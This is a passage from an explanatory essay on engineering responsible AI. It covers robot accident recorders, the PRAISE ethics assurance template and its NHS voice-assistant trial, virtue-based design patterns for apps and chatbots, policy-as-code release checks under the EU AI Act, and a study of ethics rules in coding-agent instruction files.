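The third accident, which Winfield, Webb and colleagues staged in Bristol in February 2024, has the fullest report, *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024). In the scenario, Paul, a warehouse worker, wears a powered suit that helps him lift boxes. He scuffles with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then ignores advice to take a break and keeps working alone. A box falls on his face, and he later reports that the suit stopped him from raising his hands. Student volunteers played most of the parts, and one of the paper's authors played the manufacturer's expert.

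The recorder took twelve readings a second. Six covered muscle signals and the commands the suit derived from them, and the other six covered the position, torque and temperature of the two elbows. The team secretly planned to cause the second accident by cutting the power, and did so when Paul was not moving a box. An unplanned fault that day also kept the muscle signals out of the log.

The two investigators soon realised that they had two accidents to explain:

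| | The scuffle | The falling box |
|---|---|---|
| What the log showed | No arm movement by the suit at the time | Every reading dropped to zero when Paul fell |
| What the log lacked | Muscle signals | A way to tell a dead robot from a dead recorder |
| Conclusion | Paul may not have pushed Mike | The suit lost power |
| Confidence | Low | High |

The log might have missed a push even with the muscle signals, because it covered only Paul's upper arms and elbows and he could have used his shoulder. Witnesses supplied facts that no sensor measured, such as the argument, the manager's advice and the missing supervisor. The investigators based their recommendations on both the log and the witnesses. Two are workplace rules about keeping a distance from the wearer and obeying an instruction to stop. The others would change the suit so that it does not freeze under load when the power fails and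 an alarm warns the wearer about failed muscle sensors.

Winfield and colleagues describe the zeros as "clear and unambiguous" evidence of a power loss, but they also report that a later discussion revealed zeros could equally mean a broken recorder. The log alone therefore did not justify high confidence in a power loss, although that conclusion was correct. To address this, they recommend a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is on and working.

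The investigators also had no exoskeleton expert on the team and found the data hard to interpret. They wanted software that could plot the readings or play them back, which level 5 of the IEEE standard requires. They thought they would have asked better questions if they had read the log before the interviews, but warned that a log can be persuasive while recording only part of what happened.

When a team stages an accident, it knows the true cause and can check the investigators' answer. But nobody gave the same accident to a second team without the log, which would have been the obvious way to measure what the recorder adds. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) set out a plan to exclude project researchers from the investigating team. Carl Macrae, who led the exoskeleton investigation, is a leading authority on accidents, but he also co-wrote that plan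 and the project's investigation framework. The trials exposed faults that a review on paper would probably have missed. They are good evidence that people can use the recorder, but weak evidence of how often it would lead to the right answer in a real accident.

### Decisions that the pattern leaves open

A company that wants to install the recorder still has to decide how much to record about bystanders. In an article for the World Economic Forum (2022), the RoboTIPS team described logging everything a robot acts on, including voices, images and brainwaves. In Rose's flat, that would cover the cleaner and the neighbour, who never chose to have a robot. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) instead recommends logging only what the robot's current tasks require and using lights to show people when it is recording.

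These aims conflict because nobody knows before an accident which data will explain it. Deleting images after a few minutes unless something goes wrong would be a compromise, but Rose's robot never detected her fall, so it would have deleted the images that mattered. The hospital cleaning robot in the IEEE example avoids the problem by logging no personal data, which is reasonable for a machine that only cleans floors. A care robot has to observe people, and *Beyond Tasks* (2026) still treats what a home robot should collect, and for how long, as research questions.

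Access to the log is also undecided. The draft specification has no rule about it, and the recorder's different purposes call for different rules. Aviation investigators may use what they collect in major accidents only to improve safety, not to punish people or support legal claims, so that witnesses speak openly. Winfield and Jirotka also want the recorder to help establish responsibility, and under IEEE 7001, lawyers are expected to draw on investigators' information. A care worker who expects the log to end up in court may be less frank with an investigator. Designers would also like to use the data to fix bugs, which *Humanoid Factors* would allow only with explicit consent. A company could set separate access rights for each purpose, but a court might still order it to hand over the log.

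It is also unclear who must investigate. Winfield and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that Britain had no body to investigate robot accidents. They noted that a care home could report one to the care regulator or the workplace safety regulator, but doubted that either had the expertise. They proposed a team with an independent leader, independent experts on robots and human-robot interaction, a manager from the site and an engineer from the manufacturer. Outside regulated settings, a family could only contact the manufacturer and hope that it took the accident seriously. A recorder doesn't solve this problem, because somebody still needs the authority to demand the log and the duty to read it.

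### Logging since 2025

Winfield's group always wanted legal backing. UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* describes the group's proposal that the law require a recorder in all robots and some other AI systems. The team later presented the draft specification to a parliamentary group, according to the Responsible Technology Institute's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots*. In February 2025, a conference on AI safety in Paris called for mandatory incident reporting, which Winfield had lobbied for (Winfield, 2025, *Paris conference on Safe and Ethical AI*). Reporting would at least produce statistics on robot accidents, but it would not replace investigating them.

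The closest legal requirement is in the European Union's AI Act, under which systems classed as high-risk must be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Companies must keep the logs for at least six months, and the provider must report serious incidents to the authorities and investigate them. These rules settle two of the open questions, how long to keep records and who investigates, although the provider has a strong interest in the findings. The Act does not prescribe a format like the RoboTIPS one, and these rules cover a care robot only if its AI counts as high-risk.

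Engineers are building similar recorders for their own reasons. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends logging all the data from a robot's run, including sensors, control variables and the state of its behaviour over time, ideally without loss. It also recommends software with a time slider and a 3D reconstruction of the robot's movements, much like the playback tool the exoskeleton investigators wanted. These tools are meant to help engineers diagnose failures without the stress of watching the robot live. A manufacturer with such a system already has most of the technology an ethical black box needs, but would still have to protect the log from tampering and let outsiders read it.

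## Patterns built from ethical principles

The ethical black box is a device, and Winfield and Jirotka had to argue separately that it serves accountability. Two university teams have tried to build the ethical reasoning into the pattern itself. Researchers at York wrote a template for arguing that using a particular AI system is ethically acceptable. A team at Notre Dame in Indiana searched popular apps for features that encourage virtue and wrote them up as design patterns.

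### Assurance cases and argument patterns

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. Most are safety cases, which regulators in fields such as aviation and defence often read before approving a system. Britain's offshore industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988.

The writer starts with a main claim, or goal, and breaks it into smaller goals until each is specific enough to support with evidence, such as a test report. The writer also explains why the smaller goals together support the larger one. A reader can then find the weakest claim and dispute it. The argument is not a proof, because new evidence can defeat any part of it.

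An argument pattern is a template for the reasoning in an assurance case, which teams can reuse much as they would a software design pattern. In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) wrote one for ethics, called PRAISE. They thought existing tools, such as fairness metrics and model cards, dealt with one issue at a time and gave teams no way to weigh the issues against each other.

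The main goal in PRAISE is that the use of the system will be ethically acceptable for its intended purpose and context. The paper defines use as ethically acceptable if nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system.

### The PRAISE template, goal by goal

The main goal is supported by four principles from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not causing unjustified harm), respect for human autonomy, and justice. A fifth principle, transparency, supports these four. Porter and colleagues illustrate the template with an imaginary driverless taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to places within a five-mile-wide area.

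The team begins with beneficence and names every group that should gain from the service. It then has to support several claims about each benefit. In this example, the benefit and the claims come from the paper, while some of the evidence is illustrative:

| What the team has to show | Entry for pedestrians near the station |
|---|---|
| The group benefits | Cars injure fewer pedestrians |
| The kind of benefit | Physical safety |
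| How likely it is | Injury rates in trials, compared with those for human drivers |
| How much it matters to the group | Consultation with pedestrians or their representatives |
| That it will last | Injury figures for as long as the service runs |

The template sets no standard for how much evidence is enough. Suppose cars near the station injure five pedestrians a year. Even if the new taxis didn't change that rate, a three-month trial would have about a 29% chance of passing without an injury, so such a result would prove little. A developer could still cite it, but a regulator reading the case would see what evidence supports the claim and could ask for a longer trial.

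Non-maleficence has the same structure, with hazards in place of benefits and severity in place of importance. Besides crashing, the taxis might make people anxious, film passers-by, or be worse at detecting pedestrians from groups that are rare in the training data. Some risk is acceptable, for instance if it is small or if the people who bear it also benefit.

The autonomy argument covers only the people most directly exposed to the system. The system should not manipulate or deceive them, and it should act on considerations they would endorse. A lone passenger at night, for example, might not want the taxi to pick up a drunk stag party. People should also be able to give informed consent, and to stop or avoid the system if it goes wrong. Since pedestrians can't realistically consent to every passing taxi, Porter and colleagues think a trustworthy regulator may consent for them, which is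 practical but gives the individual pedestrian no extra say.

The team records the results for each group, whereas the register in IEEE 7000 is organised by value. For four of the groups in the taxi example, the record might look like this:

| Group | Benefits | Risks | Constraints on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier travel, perhaps at lower cost | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy | The taxi may act on priorities they do not share |
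| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Injury, anxiety, filming by the taxis | They have little chance to opt out |
| Human taxi drivers | None listed | Loss of work | As for other road users |
| Developer and operator | Mainly profit | Legal, financial and reputational damage | Not assessed |

In the justice argument, the team uses this record to judge whether the distribution is fair. This argument directly supports the main goal and begins with three rules adapted from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. No group may bear risk without benefit, any group that bears risk for minimal benefit must be compensated, and nobody who bears risk may have their autonomy unduly constrained. The current distribution fails this test for the human taxi drivers, so the city would have to offer them something, such as retraining. Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that deployment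 would be unacceptable if the team could not fix such a problem.

Next, the team checks whether the service would entrench existing inequalities. Disabled people might be unable to use the taxis, or poorer residents might have to go further to find affordable transport. Finally, specialists and representatives of the affected groups discuss the whole distribution and adjust it until everyone can endorse it. They might agree to the service on condition that the council publishes air-quality figures and reconsiders the taxis if air quality falls below an agreed level.

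Transparency is about whether people can check all these claims. They need information about the machine, such as a taxi's warning to a remote operator that bad weather is affecting its sensors, and about human decisions, such as why the developers chose one data set over another. The template requires this information to be sufficient, true, relevant and clear, but Porter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established the right amount.

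### Judging whether an objection is reasonable

The word "reasonably" is important because anyone can object to anything. Porter and colleagues considered the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society, but doubted that people in a meeting could reason that way. They preferred the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's approach, in which everyone looks for a conclusion that others with the same aim could not reject.

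They also saw that powerful participants might dominate the discussion. As safeguards, they propose adequate representation for the most vulnerable groups and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion focused on its ethical aim. These are sensible, but that person's independence will depend partly on who appoints and pays them.

A harder problem is that the definition of acceptability is hypothetical, while the final discussion is between real people. A taxi driver might turn down retraining and still object. The group can keep negotiating or decide that the objection is unreasonable, but deciding that requires the judgement the discussion was meant to produce. The template helps by recording the driver's losses, so outsiders can see what the group overruled.

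People with other ethical views may also reject the rules themselves. A utilitarian might accept uncompensated job losses if the taxis saved enough lives, whereas PRAISE would block the service. Porter and colleagues reply that they claim their principles are a credible way to reach acceptable uses of AI, not a necessary one. Participants may bring other principles to the final discussion, but Hansson's rules apply before that discussion starts, so the utilitarian would have to persuade the team to change the template.

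Porter and colleagues also answer Munn, a critic who calls AI ethics principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. They point out that PRAISE explains its contested terms and has a set place for trade-offs, which is a fair answer to the charge of meaninglessness. On enforcement, they expect ethical frameworks to increasingly shape regulation, which may happen, but a company that skips PRAISE today faces no penalty.

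### A trial on an NHS phone assistant

Dora is an automated voice assistant from the company Ufonia. It makes routine clinical phone calls to patients, such as follow-ups after cataract surgery, and refers anyone with worrying symptoms to a clinician. In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) applied PRAISE to Dora over four workshops. By then, 12 NHS trusts had already commissioned Dora.

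There was good evidence that Dora benefited patients and hospitals. In one study, 170 patients with an average age of 76 gave it a median score of 9 out of 10. In another, 445 of the 742 patients who completed a call no longer needed an appointment with a clinician. Patients who couldn't use Dora might also benefit from shorter waits. In one service, the average wait for follow-up was six weeks before Dora was introduced, and the target afterwards was three to four weeks.

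The case for clinicians was much weaker. The team had assumed that handing over routine calls would help them, but realised that clinicians left with only the difficult cases might burn out faster. Trainees might also lose a chance to practise. Clinicians had little say in whether their hospital used Dora, and they could not easily step in while it was calling a list of patients, perhaps 80 at the same time. Yet they might be blamed if a call went wrong.

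This is the trial's most useful result, because a team checking only patient safety could easily have missed it. It also exposes a gap in the template. Porter and colleagues had left responsibility out of PRAISE and planned a separate argument for it, but uncertainty about who was responsible was one of the main problems in the first real application.

The workshops ended with suggested changes, such as clearer rules on clinicians' liability and the option of a human caller for patients who want one. Kaas and colleagues do not report that anyone had made them. They found no clear breach of Hansson's rules, but this finding assumes that the constraints on clinicians were not "undue", and they did not specify what would count as undue in a hospital.

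The participants were the paper's own team, and three of its six authors worked for Ufonia. The people with most reason to object had not taken part. Kaas and colleagues call the results interim and planned to include patient representatives, frontline clinicians and regulators later. They also acknowledge that no common scale exists for comparing, say, a patient's health with a clinician's professional skill.

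The trial shows that a team can work through the template and find neglected problems with it, but not that the template finds more than another method would or that affected people would accept the result. The University of York's guidance page *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)*, which describes the framework as a possible "gold standard", still uses the Dora study as its example of PRAISE in action.

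### From ethics cases to AI safety cases

Other ethics cases make narrower claims. *Fair by design* (2024) uses an open-source tool, Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance, to address the fairness of AI that supports clinical decisions. *E-LENS* (2025) starts from users' requirements and argues that a model meets a defined set of ethical requirements. A narrower claim is easier to support with evidence, but a case based on users' requirements could easily leave out the taxi drivers, who are not users of the service.

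The York group has instead made PRAISE part of a larger approach. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) call for safety cases that are "balanced, integrated and grounded" (BIG). According to the University of York's *The BIG Argument*, balance means addressing safety alongside other ethical issues. The approach combines PRAISE with two technical methods, one for autonomous systems in complex environments and one for machine-learning components. It also covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI.

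PRAISE requires evidence that hazards are under control but does not specify how to produce it. Combining it with the technical methods makes sense because they can supply some of that evidence, though they are less likely to help with questions such as how much a taxi service constrains a resident's autonomy.

Interest in safety cases has grown quickly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks, and that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have built templates for particular arguments. One template is for an "inability" argument, which claims that a model lacks the skill to do serious damage through cyberattacks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the claims and arguments in AI safety cases into reusable types, such as claims that a system is safe only under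 certain constraints. A developer could complete an inability argument without considering who benefits from the model or who loses work because of it, which are questions PRAISE would add.

*Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?* reports, however, that experts disagree about the value of assurance cases, partly because asking people to argue that a system is safe may encourage motivated reasoning. This risk is probably greater for ethics, because a developer can more easily convince itself of a convenient interpretation of "undue" than of a convenient crash rate. Porter and colleagues intend PRAISE for challenging claims as well as justifying them, so one remedy would be to have critics fill in the same template independently.

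### Finding virtuous design patterns in existing apps

Conwill, Levis and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for the Common Good*, start from virtue ethics, the theory of good character behind one of IEEE 7000's three questions. Their patterns are for interface designers, and the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a technology and a tradition of virtue.
2. Work out what the virtues mean for that technology. For example, a video service that respects temperance would not encourage people to watch for hours.
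3. List the features of existing products, decide which ones uphold or violate the virtues, and turn recurring good features, or the opposites of bad ones, into patterns. Netflix's autoplay violates temperance, so the pattern might be to play only videos that the viewer selects.
4. Interview people to check whether the patterns reflect the virtues and whether anyone would want them.

Conwill and colleagues developed design patterns for social media from Catholic Social Teaching, the part of Catholic doctrine about human dignity and the good of society. They used six of its principles, including solidarity (concern for people throughout the world) and subsidiarity (making decisions at the lowest suitable level). They examined X, TikTok, BeReal, Gmail and Discord, drafted eleven patterns and kept seven.

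The pattern "Chats Over Feeds" came from a contrast between Gmail, where people exchange private messages of limited length, and the endless public feeds of X and TikTok. The complete entry, in slightly shortened wording, is:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Chats Over Feeds |
| Intent | Promote more intentional conversations: more individual and private communication, with replies from those involved |
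| Solution | Where possible, favour chat-style designs over feed-style ones |
| Consequences | A feed suits some applications better, so the designer must weigh the two but should usually prefer chat |
| Virtues embodied | Human life and dignity; care of God's creation; the option for the poor and vulnerable |

The pattern is linked to creation because people who spend less time scrolling have more attention left for the natural world. The option for the poor and vulnerable covers users' well-being, which endless feeds may harm. A designer can see exactly where they disagree with this reasoning, which is harder with a pattern in CSIRO's catalogue that only lists the relevant principles.

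Conwill and colleagues took the patterns from widely used products, so designers know that the features can work. They acknowledge that the original designers were probably solving usability problems and that any virtue was incidental. Their analysis of Gmail is rather generous. They say that email takes only as much attention as reading a message requires, which many people with full inboxes would dispute.

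### Testing for virtue

The researchers interviewed 24 technology workers. Participants saw each pattern's name, intent and solution, but not its drawbacks or virtues, and judged its likely overall effect on social media. All 24 approved of "Notification Intentionality", which limits an app to essential notifications. For "Chats Over Feeds", 12 expected a positive effect, 11 were ambivalent and one expected a negative effect. "No Lurking", which hides other people's posts until the user has posted, did worst, with 13 negative answers and six positive.

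To find out whether the patterns embodied the virtues, the researchers grouped participants' comments into eight values and eight concerns and decided which principles each one upheld or violated. They then scored each pattern on each principle by subtracting the mentions against it from the mentions in favour. By their published counts, Chats Over Feeds had 55 mentions in favour of life and dignity and 21 against, for a net score of 34. On solidarity it scored minus 6, with 18 in favour and 24 against, because participants worried about seeing fewer ideas and meeting fewer people.

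These scores depend heavily on how the researchers themselves classified the values. Six of the eight values count towards life and dignity, but only one, users' control, counts towards subsidiarity, so it is unsurprising that the patterns scored well on life and dignity and lower than intended on subsidiarity. Conwill and colleagues suggest that designing for one virtue may give rise to others, but the scoring method could explain much of the difference. The interviewees also gave opinions about descriptions, so their answers don't show whether anybody becomes more considerate after using chats.

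Conwill and colleagues accept that turning virtues into features is subjective, but argue that designers have to start somewhere. They invite people from other cultures and traditions to revise the patterns or write their own. As evidence of wider appeal, they report that an atheist and an agnostic both said the principles resonated with their own values, though one would put less emphasis on the nuclear family. But 18 of the 24 participants were Catholic and three were Protestant, and two non-believers are too few to establish wider appeal.

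A designer who doesn't share the religion can still adopt a pattern, such as one that reduces notifications, for secular reasons. The religious argument matters more when patterns conflict or cost money, because then the designer needs a reason to prefer one principle over another. Five of the eight participants with relevant product experience doubted that large technology companies would adopt the patterns, since many of the patterns reduce the time people spend in an app. Conwill and colleagues share this doubt and have more hope for community and open-source projects.

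### Theologians, engineers and chatbots

A follow-up study, *Bringing Religious Values Into Design* (Conwill, Scheirer and colleagues, 2025), tested whether engineers need religious training to understand the link between principles and patterns. Eight theologians and eight software engineers with no strong religious affiliation chose patterns that fitted each Catholic principle. The groups often gave similar answers. Where they differed, the theologians understood the principles more broadly, but the engineers had not misunderstood them.

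This is encouraging for teams without a theologian. But participants chose from patterns that researchers had already written to embody these principles, which is much easier than inventing a feature from a principle. The study also provides little evidence about whether a theologian from another tradition would accept the patterns.

*Is It Possible to Make Chatbots Virtuous?* (Lad, Conwill and Scheirer, 2026) applies the same procedure and the same Catholic principles to large language models. It presents five patterns, including one against making chatbots seem human and another, "Careful Context", that favours smaller context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), partly to save energy. In interviews with 13 people with technical backgrounds, each pattern had more supporters than opponents. "Rights Reinforcement" had the most support, with 12 positive answers and one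 ambivalent.

Participants' objections were more revealing than the scores. One said that "my set of ethics might be different from someone else's", and that ethical guardrails influence how people use these systems. Another pointed out that a police investigator may have a legitimate reason to ask about disturbing subjects that Rights Reinforcement could block. These objections matter more for chatbots than for social media, because one chatbot may serve people with very different beliefs and jobs. Lad and colleagues argue that the answers support using smaller models specialised for particular uses, which would let an investigator's tool follow different rules from a general chatbot.

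The procedure was also harder to apply to language models than to social media. Most language models have much the same chat interface, so the researchers had fewer designs to compare, and participants doubted whether some of the patterns were technically feasible. Lad and colleagues say the next step is to build Rights Reinforcement and find out whether those doubts and the trade-offs hold up in practice.

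## Principles turned into rules that machines read

A PRAISE case or a virtuous design pattern has no effect until a person reads it. Two newer forms of guidance are written for both people and software to read. An automated release check compares an AI system with a set of rules and can stop its release. An instruction file directs an AI coding agent, a program that writes and changes software with varying amounts of supervision.

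### How a rule blocks a release

Most software teams release new versions through a pipeline, a fixed series of automatic steps that build the software, test it and put it into service. A release check adds a step in which a separate program, called a policy engine, applies a rule to data about the new version. Engineers write the rule in a programming language to express a legal or ethical requirement, a practice called policy as code. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes how a pipeline sends structured data to Open Policy Agent, a common policy engine, which returns a decision.

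Suppose the bank has three conditions for a new loan model. Logging must be on, the bank must keep the logs for at least 184 days (six months), and the approval gap between men and women must stay within two percentage points, as in the validator example. In Rego, the engine's language, the rule could look like this:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.logging_on
    input.log_days >= 184
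    input.approval_gap <= 0.02
}
```

The pipeline collects the three values and sends them to the engine. If the gap is 3.1 points, the answer is "false" and the release stops. The first line makes "false" the answer unless every condition holds, so a missing measurement also blocks the model. Engineers call such a gate fail-closed. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of such methods, describes one design with fail-closed gates at several stages, from data preparation to operation. Another design has stricter gates for riskier models, for example by requiring human approval.

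The engine only compares values and doesn't examine the model, so a biased model can pass if the script that measures the approval gap has a bug. The engine doesn't enforce its result either, so somebody has to configure the pipeline to act on it and decide who may override it.

Each run can also leave records. With the tool in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026), a developer adds a few lines around the code that trains a model. The tool then stores digital fingerprints of the data, a list of software components, details of the computer, carbon emissions and the result of each check, in a standard format that an auditor's software can read. If a check fails, the tool produces a list of open risks, each linked to the failed result. That list is probably the most useful record for the team, because it shows what still needs fixing.

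### Where the numbers come from

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, turned the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into 43 pass/fail checks. Some run before release, some at the moment of release and some while the system is in use, much like CSIRO's continuous validator. They fall into six groups:

| Subject | Checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 9 | The system withstands a set share of simulated attacks |
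| Risk management | 8 | A change to the documents the system draws on triggers a new assessment |
| Data | 7 | The supplier of the underlying model has published a summary of its training data |
| Human oversight | 7 | An irreversible action waits for a person's approval |
| Record-keeping | 7 | Each log entry identifies the request it belongs to |
| Monitoring of output | 5 | Answers do not vary with a customer's apparent age or income |

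The Act requires "appropriate levels" of robustness, but a check needs a number. Paul and Nandy set the pass mark at the higher of two figures: a floor from a published benchmark or standard, and the level the provider claimed in its own documentation, minus a declared tolerance. If a provider claims that its system withstands 95% of simulated attacks, the tolerance is three points and the floor is 90%, the pass mark is 92%. All three inputs are recorded with their sources so that an assessor can dispute any of them, which is much better than burying a number in a script. However, a provider that claimed only 91% would have a pass mark of 90%. Because providers can make the test easier by claiming less, the floor has to be demanding.

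In one of Paul and Nandy's case studies, the amount of human review required depends on how a phrase is interpreted. A chatbot gave 12,000 answers a day, and staff read 50 of them. A check was meant to ensure that staff read enough to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. If that means seeing at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, staff would need to read 59 answers a day, nine more than they did. If it means estimating the error rate to within five percentage points, they would need to read about 370. Both interpretations are reasonable, but the check flagged 50 as far too few, which fits the second.

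The fairness checks repeat the same question many times while changing a detail about the customer, such as age band or region. They then compare the system's answers on eight measures, including how strongly each answer recommends something and how much it stresses risk. The system passes if no measure differs significantly between groups. But a small sample makes a real difference harder to detect, so a team could pass by asking fewer questions. A rule like this needs a minimum number of test questions as well as a significance level.

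### Record-keeping, from ethics guideline to check

The AI Act's duty to keep records has a counterpart in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which an expert group presented in April 2019. Transparency is one of the guidelines' seven requirements. According to LIST's *Seven principles for achieving trustworthy AI*, a summary on a Luxembourg website for testing AI models, this includes ensuring that AI systems are traceable.

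The guidelines connect traceability with explanation. Another summary, *European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), quotes their statement that other measures, such as traceability and auditability, may be necessary when an explanation is unavailable. It also quotes the guidelines on people's ability to "contest and seek effective redress", which depends partly on explanations. If nobody can explain why a model rejected a loan applicant, a good log could partly make up for the missing explanation.

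*Article 12* of the AI Act, which creates the automatic logging duty that may apply to care robots, also uses the word "traceability". The logs are meant to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support monitoring once the product is on the market, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation. They are not meant to help the rejected applicant, who would have to rely on other law, such as the GDPR's right to contest certain automated decisions.

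The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that pick out faces in a crowd. Their logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For every other system, the provider has to work out what to log from its risk assessment and the system's purpose, as the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* points out.

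Paul and Nandy wrote seven checks for this duty. They test whether the log is complete, resists tampering, lasts long enough, follows a set format and is easy to export, and whether each entry links to a request and to an article of the Act. The last row of this table is an illustration of what the bank might add:

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Ethics guidelines, 2019 | AI systems are traceable |
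| AI Act, 2024 | High-risk systems can record relevant events automatically throughout their lifetime |
| Paul and Nandy's checks, 2026 | The log passes seven tests, such as resistance to tampering |
| The bank's own rule | Every loan decision has an entry with the request number, the model version, the data used and the main reasons for the result |

The bank needs that last rule because none of the seven checks covers the reason for a decision. A robot recorder that stores movements but not reasons has the same shortcoming.

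Ordinary logs may also miss what people do. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and errors is not enough to comply when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion about who does what or from poor oversight. For example, if a loan officer approved every recommendation within two seconds, a log of the model's output would look normal, and only a record of the officer's actions would reveal the problem. It is unclear whether the law requires such a record, since Article 12 doesn't list what to log for a loan system.

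No company has to comply with the article yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. As the law stands in December 2026, record-keeping becomes compulsory on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses, which include credit assessment according to the National Law Review. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

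Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private bank that launches its loan software in November 2027 could avoid the duty for years if it made no significant design changes. The bank might be unsure whether retraining the model counts as such a change, and a release check can't settle that legal question.

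### Evidence on release checks

Paul and Nandy tried their checks on two systems, the advisory chatbot and a generator of marketing text. The checks found all twelve problems that lawyers and engineers had found by hand, eight in the chatbot and four in the generator. Auditing the chatbot took 18 hours instead of 72, and people spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures that the checks had flagged. So automation mainly saved time on collecting evidence, which people still had to interpret.

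The best result concerned a problem that an occasional audit can easily miss. The chatbot looked up its answers in a collection of 84,000 documents, which the company rebuilt every week without reassessing the system. Over six weeks, three rebuilds raised the rate of invented answers from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions. The model had not changed, and nobody had updated its documentation. The check caught the first rebuild because it compares a fingerprint of the documents with the one from the last assessment. It can't distinguish a harmful rebuild from a harmless one, but it prompts someone to investigate.

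Two systems are a small sample, and finding the same problems as an earlier audit is a limited test. The paper does not report false alarms, or whether the people who wrote the checks already knew what the audit had found. It reports that the checks cover all 43 criteria, but those criteria are its own. Paul and Nandy warn that passing certifies only what somebody wrote into the rules, which falls well short of proving that a system is ethical.

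The November 2026 review by Nirujan and colleagues covers the wider research on running AI systems responsibly. They found 2,590 records in six databases and kept 29 studies. They then added 11 by following citations and four by checking recent conferences and workshops, for a total of 44.

Accountability and audit had the strongest coverage, followed by compliance and governance. Human oversight had less, and few studies explained who should review a decision or how that review fits into the release process. Sustainability was absent, even though at least one compliance tool already records carbon emissions. Researchers seem to have left it out because they concentrate on what regulators and auditors ask for.

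The studies also concentrate on the later stages of a system's life. The review's map of topics has 34 entries for deployment but only one for data labelling, in which people mark the examples a model will learn from. Suppose the bank trains its model on past decisions by biased loan officers. A release check might detect the resulting gap in approvals, but the team would have to go back to the data to fix it.

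Many of the 44 studies propose architectures or prototypes, and few follow a method through long use in a real organisation. They are good evidence that engineers can build these gates, but not that the gates still work after a year of changes in laws, models and staff. Nirujan and colleagues point out that rules can go out of date and that different people may turn the same principle into different rules.

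The reviewers also had trouble agreeing on which studies to include. Two of them screened the studies, and their initial Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.43 for titles and abstracts and only 0.28 for full texts. They settled their differences by discussion, but another pair might well have chosen a different set of studies. The gaps in coverage are therefore a rough guide, though a topic missing from all 44 studies is unlikely to be a major one in this field.

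### Instruction files for coding agents

AI coding agents read configuration files that developers keep alongside their code. The best-known kind is a context file such as AGENTS.md, which gives general instructions for a project in ordinary language. "Skills" and "commands" give instructions for particular tasks, and "subagents" are helpers with their own instructions. Developers can also write "hooks", which are scripts that run automatically at set moments, and settings that allow or block certain actions.

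In October 2026, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, reported on 40,079 of these files from 8,893 public software projects, or repositories, on the code-sharing site GitHub. They looked for statements that matched any of Australia's eight AI ethics principles, the same set that CSIRO began with. They found such statements in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the repositories:

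| Principle | Share of files | A typical instruction to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% | Wait for a person's approval before making a change |
| Transparency and explainability | 16.0% | Summarise what you changed and why |
| Privacy protection and security | 15.1% | Keep passwords and keys out of code and logs |
| Reliability and safety | 14.4% | Avoid actions that nobody can undo |
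| Fairness | 5.6% | Make text translatable and screens accessible |
| Contestability | 1.2% | Report your judgement calls so that the user can override them |
| Human-centred values | 1.2% | Offer options instead of steering the user |
| Human, social and environmental wellbeing | 0.6% | Limit the work you create for volunteers |

The instructions are often very specific. One file states that the agent's output "has been compiled, not tested - do not call it working or verified". Another protects volunteers from too many proposed changes (pull requests, or PRs): "An agent MUST NOT open more than 10 PRs per day per operator". An engineer can act on either without knowing anything about ethics. The second also shows that even wellbeing, the rarest principle, can be made into a precise rule.

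Gao and colleagues counted statements that match a principle, whatever the developer's motive. Keeping passwords out of code is ordinary good practice, and many developers who wrote that rule were probably not thinking about ethics. The 39.4% therefore measures how often the content of the principles appears, not how often developers consult the principles.

### How the researchers checked the count

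Gao and colleagues used two open language models to classify 40,000 files, which were too many to read by hand. They split the files into 229,816 sections and asked each model whether a section was related to ethics and, if so, which principles it matched. A file counted as related to ethics if either model flagged any part of it. Three of the researchers also labelled 1,055 files, using 93 to improve the models' instructions and the other 962 to test the result.

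The wording of those instructions made a large difference. When the models had only the definitions of the principles, they flagged about 13% of the files and missed roughly two thirds of the relevant ones. After the researchers added examples of borderline cases, the models flagged 39.4% of the files. With results weighted to represent the whole collection, about 85% of the files flagged in the final version were relevant, and the models found about 89% of all relevant files. The false positives and missed files nearly cancel out, and correcting for both puts the estimated share of relevant files at about 38%.

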